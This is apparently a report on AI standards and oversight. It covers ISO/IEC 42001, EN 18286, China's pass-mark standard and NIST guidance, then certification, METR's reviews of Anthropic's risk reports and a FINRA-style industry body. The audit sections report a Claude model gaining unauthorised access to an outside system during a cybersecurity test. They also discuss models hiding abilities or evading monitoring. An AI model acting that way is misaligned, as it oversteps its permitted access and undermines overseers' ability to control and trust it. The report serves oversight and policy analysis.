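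Legislators can also offer companies that follow a standard a safe harbour, a defence against legal claims. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's voluntary risk framework for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. The defence resembles the EU's presumption but is easier to claim in one respect, because Texas accepts any such framework, whereas the Commission reviews each standard before companies can benefit from following it.

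Standards can matter in court even when no statute mentions them. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common practice in the industry is evidence of what was reasonable, though not conclusive evidence. In an American case of 1932, the owner of two tugboats was liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time. A frontier developer could lose a case despite doing what all its competitors did, if a court found that the whole industry had been careless.

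A company's own rules can also become evidence against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI weakened its Model Spec rules on how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If courts accept such arguments, publishing detailed rules will carry a legal risk. Developers might then follow their rules more carefully or write vaguer ones.

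Insurers have begun to set conditions too. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose insurer uses these clauses may have to buy separate cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist in this field, has written its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and links insurance to certification against it. A company that finds the conditions too strict can go without this insurance, unless a customer or lender insists on it.

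## What published AI standards require of generative models

Laws, contracts and insurers increasingly refer to AI standards, but these standards differ widely in what they require of a developer. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's EN 18286 mostly govern how a company organises its work, and let the company decide how safe its model has to be. A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets pass marks for a model's answers.

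### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that they follow the same cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting as ISO 9001.

| Clause | What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out whom its AI affects and set the boundaries of the management system | Which products and teams are inside the boundaries |
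| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy promises |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, plan how to treat them and set objectives | Which risks are acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and records | How much to spend on them |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans | How to build and test each system |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | What to measure, and how often |
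| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system | Which corrections are adequate |

Clause 6 matters most for safety. It requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment, which examines how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The company then goes through the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A, which cover areas such as data, suppliers and the system's life cycle. According to Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, the company must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it will use and justifies leaving out the rest. A developer that builds everything itself could leave out a control on suppliers.

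ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define unacceptable risk. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the definition has to come from the context, a contract or the law. Suppose one company accepts dangerous medical advice from its chatbot in one conversation out of a million, while another accepts it in one out of a thousand. Both could conform to the standard if they assessed the risk, recorded their reasons and followed their own plans.

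A certificate therefore covers the company's procedures and doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical equipment, notes that the standard also assigns no technical security levels to a system's components.

The procedures still have some value, because a company that has recorded who accepts a risk, and why, will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about it. But frontier developers already do much of this under their own frameworks, so ISO/IEC 42001 would probably change more at a small company that has never written its procedures down.

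### The quality system in EN 18286

EN 18286 is more demanding because it has to support the EU AI Act. The details below come from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 public enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). The published version may be worded differently, but BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists much the same subjects, so the overall structure seems unchanged.

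The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the AI Act, whereas quality in ISO 9001 includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft, a hiring tool that satisfies employers would still be of poor quality if it discriminated against older applicants.

This legal purpose also limits how much the standard can leave to companies. Smith points out that JTC 21 could not let providers make arbitrary choices, such as picking from a list of controls as they do under ISO/IEC 42001. A provider must show how it meets each of the AI Act's essential requirements. It can do this using harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications, other standards or a method of its own. If it uses its own method, it must justify the choice and provide objective evidence that the method works.

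Before releasing a system, the provider must turn the legal requirements into technical ones that are complete, unambiguous and possible to check. The AI Act requires human oversight, for example, so a provider of hiring software might specify that a recruiter can reverse any ranking and see which information produced it. The provider then writes test plans for the system's intended purpose and for misuse it can reasonably foresee. The plans must describe the conditions of each test so that someone else could reproduce it, and include numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting the results.

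The provider chooses those limits, and the draft doesn't give a number. One provider might decide that its hiring tool passes if the selection rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points, while a competitor allows 10. Both would have to justify their choice as part of managing risk, and an authority could challenge it. Writing down the limit before testing also prevents a company from quietly changing it after seeing the result. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, so this part of the draft would constrain a frontier developer if it applied to one.

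The provider's duties continue after release:

- It must monitor each system until nobody uses it any more, and define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives.
- It must report a serious incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days in other cases.
- It must review every change to a system, including unintended ones, and check whether the risks are still acceptable.

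The draft's rules on change matter for generative models, which developers update often. A provider can describe expected changes in advance, along with the tests each new version must pass and the limits it must stay within. The provider could then avoid repeating the whole assessment for a routine update, though this approach would be hard to use for a new model with abilities that nobody predicted.

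Some of the draft's most ambitious passages are not binding. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft states that providers "should consider" consulting the people whose rights a system may affect. An accompanying example calls it essential to consult workers about systems for recruiting or managing them, but examples don't create requirements, so a provider could conform without consulting any job applicants.

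EN 18286 also depends on other standards that JTC 21 has not finished. It requires a risk management system and refers providers to EN 18228 for one way to build it, but EN 18228 was still a draft in 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18228:2026*, 2026). Until JTC 21 finishes it, a provider that follows EN 18286 may still have to decide for itself how to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

A frontier developer would mostly encounter EN 18286 through its customers. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue describes the standard as mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems. Under the standard, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model must set criteria for choosing the supplier and verify that the model meets its requirements. The AI Act also generally requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, and it requires suppliers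 of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance they will provide.

### China's pass marks

GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services offered to the public in China. The authorities issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because the standard supports the filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, as Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) explains. The figures here come from a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

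The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

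A provider tests its model with questions on these risks. It must keep three banks of questions and update them at least once a month.

| What the tester checks | Minimum question bank or data | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 marked by software | At least 90% in both |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
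| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | All data of each type | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it every week.

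The limit on refusals is sensible because a model could otherwise pass the safety test by refusing to answer almost anything. The questions a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as on gender and health. A chatbot therefore has to answer some political questions, and in a way that the testers find acceptable.

With a 90 percent pass mark, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The top grade of the AILuminate benchmark allows fewer than one unacceptable answer per 1,000, but the rates aren't directly comparable because the two tests use different questions.

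Chance also affects the result. If 89 percent of a model's answers to a bank of 2,000 questions would be acceptable, the model has about a 9 percent chance of reaching the pass mark on a random sample of 1,000 of those questions. Having to pass both the human and the software check makes passing by luck less likely.

A model can also score well on average despite a serious weakness. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks. At that minimum, a sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 questions on promoting terrorism. A model that failed all 25 and answered everything else acceptably would score 97.5 percent. The refusal test gives some protection but has the same problem. It requires only 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300, and a model may answer up to 15 questions it should have refused and still pass. A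 separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but would need larger samples.

Under China's standard, the provider also writes the questions. The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and samples are in an appendix "for reference". A company could choose questions that its model handles well, at least for its own assessment. AILuminate has the opposite weakness, because outsiders write its questions but no company has to take the test.

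Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, helped draft the standard alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The drafters built on a technical document that the same committee had published in February 2024, and the standard followed about 14 months later. EN 18286, which sets no pass marks, took 21 months from project approval.

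China's experience shows that a formal standard can set numerical limits for generative models and that leading developers can help write it. It is weaker evidence that countries could agree on such limits, because the committee didn't have to reconcile different views on what people may say about their government, as an international committee would. CSET's editors question how strictly the authorities can enforce the standard's more demanding parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

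### NIST's guidance and standards for testing

NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, applies the agency's voluntary risk framework to systems such as chatbots. It lists 12 risks, including false statements, leaks of private data and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) compares language models using technical categories from the profile, such as how well a model resists hidden instructions in the text it reads.

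The profile covers more of the dangers that frontier developers worry about than China's standard does, but it sets no thresholds that a model must meet. It might suggest that a company test a model before release and decide how much risk to tolerate, but the company can ignore the suggestion or choose a high limit.

NIST has since drafted more specific documents. Its draft guidance on misuse of powerful general-purpose models, revised in January 2025, recommends that developers manage the risk of misuse before they release a model. The guidance also covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One of NIST's zero drafts is about testing and evaluating AI systems.

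SC 42's testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, adapts methods from ordinary software testing. Language models are harder to test than a payroll program, which has one correct output for each input. A model can give many acceptable answers to one question and may answer differently the next time, so testers need rules on how to choose questions, how often to repeat them and who marks the answers. Singapore has been promoting an international standard for this, according to the Computer Weekly headline *Singapore pushes for global standard to test generative AI*.

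A shared test method may be a more realistic aim for an international committee than an agreed list of forbidden answers, because countries could adopt the same method and still set different pass marks.

### What standards and company frameworks could learn from each other

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an October 2025 memo from the University of Oxford (Ziosi, Gealy et al.), compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with existing standards on risk management. These standards include ISO 31000, on managing risk in general; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI; and ISO 14971, on medical devices. The memo mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, because risk is only one part of such a system.

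It finds that the frameworks rarely explain how a dangerous capability translates into risk. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A framework typically describes a capability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, and lists the safeguards it triggers. Readers can't tell how likely the company thinks an attack is, or whether its top threshold for biology represents as much danger as its top threshold for automated research.

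Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No AI developer has published a similar limit for a model that helps people make pathogens, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Engineers can use tests and past flights to estimate how often an aircraft part fails, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI.

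The frameworks also start with a fixed list of dangers, whereas the risk standards require a company to look for dangers systematically, including unfamiliar ones, and to record how reliable its information is. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their risk assessments as holistic, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't make clear what this means in practice. Meta is more specific. It holds workshops with outside experts and studies how different attackers might use a model.

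Companies seldom explain how they combine several test results into one judgement, or how they know that their safeguards are sufficient. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety guide for committees that write standards, recommends judging risk both before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft does this, but the memo finds it uncommon. The risk standards also stress that a company must give its risk managers enough resources, which most frameworks address vaguely or not at all.

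The standards have gaps of their own. The committees wrote them for systems with a known purpose, so the process starts with a description of how people will use the product. That works for an insulin pump but is difficult for a model that might be used both to write poems and to control a company's software. ISO also reviews its standards only about every five years.

Frontier frameworks contain several useful practices that Ziosi and colleagues rarely or never found in the standards:

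- Quick initial tests that trigger a fuller investigation if they reveal warning signs.
- Testing by outside organisations, and procedures for reporting serious incidents.
- Giving a model extra tools during tests, to see what customers might be able to do with it later.
- Safeguards designed for AI, such as filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages.

Under Guide 51, by comparison, companies should make the design itself safe where they can, then add protective devices, and rely on warnings to users last. This ranking is useful for products such as lawnmowers, but it is too general to settle whether an AI developer should filter a model's answers or keep the model from the public.

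The memo recommends that future standards combine the two approaches, and it makes a strong case for doing so in matters such as recording decisions or checking safeguards. However, it compares only published texts and acknowledges that companies may do more internally. Some of its details are also out of date because Anthropic has replaced the policy it examined. The memo's most important demand is for explicit links between thresholds, likelihood and severity, but this is also the hardest to meet. A company forced to give a probability might invent one, which could hide uncertainty that an honest description would show.

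### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer tests a new general-purpose model on 100 widely used programs, and it finds serious, previously unknown flaws in 30 of them. Programmers could use the model to repair their software, and attackers could use it to break in. The developer wants to release it as a public chatbot next month.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must assess the model's risks and potential impacts if it has included the model in its management system. The related guidance, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), has a section on failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a careful company would consider attackers. It could then decide that the benefit to programmers outweighs the danger, record its reasons and release the model, or it could decide that 30 programs are far too many.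 Either decision would comply with the standard, which wouldn't have required the test on the 100 programs.

EN 18286 probably wouldn't apply to the chatbot, since being powerful doesn't by itself make a general-purpose model a high-risk system. It would apply if another company used the model in a high-risk system, such as software that helps run a power grid. That company would have to test for foreseeable misuse of its own product, but not for everything attackers could do with the underlying model elsewhere. If the developer chose to follow EN 18286 anyway, the October 2025 draft would require it to set a verifiable limit and test the model against it before release. The developer would choose the limit, so it could allow serious flaws in at most five of the 100 programs, or in as many as 50.

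JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers attacks on high-risk AI systems, including attempts to corrupt their training data or extract confidential information. CEN-CENELEC put the draft out for enquiry in May 2026. It would help a provider protect its own system, but it isn't designed to stop a customer from using a model to hack someone else.

China's standard would require the developer to run its question tests on the chatbot, but its list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include help with hacking. The developer could include hacking questions under "other content prohibited by laws", a catch-all category that must have at least 50 questions. Even if the model failed every hacking question, it could still pass overall. The tests also evaluate answers individually, so they could miss a model that finds a flaw by working through a program for several hours. The provider would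 have to monitor for malicious input and set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal content, which might stop some attackers after release.

NIST's generative AI profile lists automated discovery of software flaws among the ways that generative AI could make cyberattacks easier, and it suggests actions for testing and managing such risks. But the profile is voluntary and doesn't specify a test result at which a developer should withhold a model.

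The rules that address this model most directly come from outside the formal standards bodies. OpenAI's framework would require safeguards before release if the model reached the framework's lower threshold for cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's has no such threshold. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to assess the risk and report on the model to the AI Office, which could ask why the developer considered 30 vulnerable programs acceptable.

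## How compliance is checked

The AI Act gives the AI Office the power to question developers. But regulators do only a small part of the world's checking against standards. More often, a company pays a private firm to examine it, and customers rely on the certificate the firm issues.

Conformity assessment means checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. At its simplest, a company checks itself and declares that it conforms. The AI Act relies on self-assessment for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, so a company that sells hiring software will usually assess its own product. Where buyers or lawmakers want more assurance, an outside organisation carries out the assessment.

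### From the developer to the accreditor

A certifier audits a company and issues a certificate if the company meets the standard. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The table shows how this worked for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025.

| Who | What they do | Rules they follow | In Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
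| Developer | Runs a management system and audits it internally | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic |
| Certifier | Audits the developer and issues the certificate | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Schellman Compliance |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work | ISO/IEC 17011 | ANSI National Accreditation Board |
| Foreign accreditation bodies | Assess the accreditation body as its peers | International recognition agreements | Its counterparts abroad |

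Test laboratories have a similar role to certifiers and their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025. The table lists no laboratories because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a test for any product. A standard with a pass mark for models would need accredited laboratories as well as auditors.

The recognition agreements grew out of two international associations of accreditation bodies, the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers and ILAC for laboratories. Signatories evaluate one another and treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a bank in Singapore can rely on Schellman's certificate without sending its own auditors to San Francisco. But the agreements don't bind governments. Where the AI Act requires outside assessment, the assessor must be a body that an EU country has designated, or one from a country that has an agreement with the EU.

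Accreditation bodies check how a certifier works, but they don't repeat its audits. Companies choose and pay their certifiers, so a strict certifier can lose business to a lenient one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 limits this conflict of interest by forbidding certifiers to advise a company on the management system they audit. Certifiers also have a reason to keep their accreditation, since customers value them much less without it.

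### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). The main addition is a set of competence criteria for the certifiers' staff, which BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) attributes to the market being new. An auditor used to checking factory quality records may not know what to ask about training data. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI poses special problems for auditors. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria when they assess a certifier, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025).

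Most of the certification procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1. The auditors first read the company's documents to judge whether it is ready. They then return to interview people and sample records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets the certificate. After that, the certifier visits at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years.

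ISO/IEC 42006 should improve these audits, but it is a standard for auditing management systems. An auditor has to understand a developer's tests well enough to check whether the company followed its own procedure. Designing a test that would catch a model hiding its abilities is a much rarer skill, and certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require it.

### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Each certificate has a scope, which lists the activities the auditor covered. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the scope, but the company makes the certificate available through its online trust centre. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of consumer products such as Claude Free to another page. Customers would need to read the scope to know whether the certificate covers everything Anthropic does, including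 work on models that it uses only internally.

Under the usual procedure, Schellman's auditors would have compared Anthropic's policies and a sample of its records with the clauses of the standard and the controls Anthropic had selected. For a new model, they might have asked to see the risk assessment, the name of the person who approved it and evidence that the planned tests took place. They had no reason to repeat the tests or decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the standard leaves that decision to the company.

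Anthropic has released several generations of models since January 2025, and the certificate would be the same whether the newest one was harmless or dangerous. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of a framework that includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. That description of the framework is fair, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the systems do behave as intended.

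A year after the announcement, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, including this one. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could easily miss such an error, and a company wouldn't necessarily lose its certificate over it, since the standard mainly requires companies to correct failures and learn from them.

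### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that compared 12 companies' safety policies, reviewed the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was low, based on eight claims. These included that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

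Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor edits after Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

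METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

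The reason for a finding of low risk matters as much as the finding. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do great harm, the finding may not hold for the next model, since developers are working to make their models more capable. A finding based on strong safeguards would give readers more confidence in the next release.

METR's next review, published on 5 November, covered the same report's section on AI that automates research. This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data from inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate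 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The best estimate is close to the doubled rate in Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well to both sides of it.

An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported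 it.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic ran a survey and recorded the results, whereas METR examined whether the results supported the conclusion. A review like METR's is therefore far more informative about risk, but it is less predictable because another team of experts might weigh the same evidence differently. Anthropic also has no certificate to lose if the evidence is weak.

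### How much confidence an audit deserves

METR "agreed" with Anthropic in both autumn reviews, although one team had read a single document and the other had seen extensive internal data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. Level 1, the recommended baseline for all frontier AI, matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and examine more of the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

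Buyers could mistake the levels for safety grades, when an audit can have a high level because the auditor established with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. A baseline set at the best current practice would require little of the developers that already invite reviewers, though it could change a good deal at companies that don't. Nobody knows whether research will make the top two levels possible before models are dangerous enough to need them.

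The proposal also recommends that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Under this rule, METR's October conclusion would lapse once Anthropic had a much more capable model. Companies might object that they would be paying for audits almost continuously, since they now release models every few weeks or months. Brundage and colleagues would limit the work by automating some monitoring and reserving thorough reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance.

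Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could benefit from a rule requiring audits.

### Access and confidentiality

A developer controls nearly all the evidence an auditor needs, and has good reasons to keep some of it secret, since it could show an attacker how a model helps with a pathogen or a competitor how the model was trained. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

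Anthropic accepted looser terms on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, after it pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

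Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August report, has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate arrangement, under which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

The ban on architecture details could matter, because if a developer adopted a design in which the model reasoned in a form that people can't read, anyone assessing its monitoring would want to know. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI model summarise it. The first method leaves most of the team relying on a few colleagues, and the second depends on how well the model summarises.

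When an audit report is redacted, readers also have to trust the auditor instead of the company. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk from automated research. The public can read those conclusions but can't check all of the reasoning behind them.

Preparing to give METR access to its records exposed a gap in one of Anthropic's own checks. The company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three incidents of unauthorised access. In August, staff assembling records for METR found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. METR hadn't yet examined those records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

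### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. A month before publishing these conditions, it chose the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

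*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also sells AI projects to its own clients, so it would have commercial reasons to avoid a damaging report even if Anthropic paid it nothing. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says neither exists yet.

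With pooled funding, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly. However, someone would still have to choose the auditors, and companies that disliked the results could stop contributing unless a law or contract prevented it. Government funding avoids dependence on the industry but could expose auditors to political pressure, which Brundage and colleagues also want to exclude.

The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and use standard contract terms, to prevent companies from choosing whichever auditor would favour them. People moving between developers and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Waiting periods make sense in an established profession, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers, and the rule would keep some of them out of auditing when auditors are scarce.

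### Too few qualified auditors

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes his view that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

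The first stage of Anthropic's search for security incidents flagged 9.2 million records for closer review. Six people reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,200 working days, or nearly 13 years, to review them all. Anthropic used Claude instead. Outside auditors will have to do something similar, and if they use the developer's own model, they need a way to check that it isn't missing evidence against itself or its maker.

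Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with tiers and endorsements for specialities. A buyer could then distinguish a team qualified to test a model's biology skills from one qualified to inspect data centre security. If accreditation comes too early, however, it may require methods that turn out to be poor, which would give weak audits official approval and exclude people with better ideas. Large consulting firms could also pay for accreditation more easily than small research groups such as METR, which have done much of the work so far.

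The proposal would also protect auditors from legal claims over good-faith work, to encourage more of them to enter the field. This could leave people harmed by a careless audit with nobody to sue, so the paper would limit the protection to auditors who follow established best practices. That condition is hard to apply while few practices are established.

### What to audit against

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practice with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. This can work, but an auditor will find almost nothing to check if a developer's policy only promises to consider its options.

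For the longer term, the paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It would be a nonprofit that writes audit standards, subject to government approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would need legislation to have real power, and some federal bills propose separate verification bodies. The paper calls for it to move at the speed of the private sector, but government approval could slow its standards down.

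In accounting, the oversight board sets rules for how auditors work, while a separate organisation writes the accounting rules, such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the accounting rules, and a similar board for AI auditors would not supply one. An auditor with full access to a developer's tests could confirm that a model found serious flaws in 30 of 100 programs, but would have no agreed rule for deciding whether 30 is too many.

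## Industry self-regulation and the role of government

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body that could write some of the missing rules for frontier models. The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members. Unlike some self-regulatory organisations, FINRA has a powerful government supervisor.

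### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, monitors each day's trading for manipulation, licenses people who work in securities and resolves disputes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

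Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that refuses to join or leaves has to give up that business.

FINRA also needs the SEC's consent for its main rules. After FINRA drafts a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. If brokers wanted a looser rule on selling risky investments to pensioners, they would have to convince the SEC as well as each other.

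FINRA's examiners visit firms, read their records and question their staff. When a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine it, suspend it or expel it. In 2021 it fined the online broker Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion ends a firm's business only because the law requires membership. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a firm facing expulsion would probably win its argument that the SEC must be able to review the decision before it takes effect. The judges doubted that a private body could lawfully expel a firm without government review.

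Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. A 2009 review for its board found that staff had received several warnings about Allen Stanford years before his fraud of about $7 billion collapsed.

### A voluntary order and a sudden shutdown

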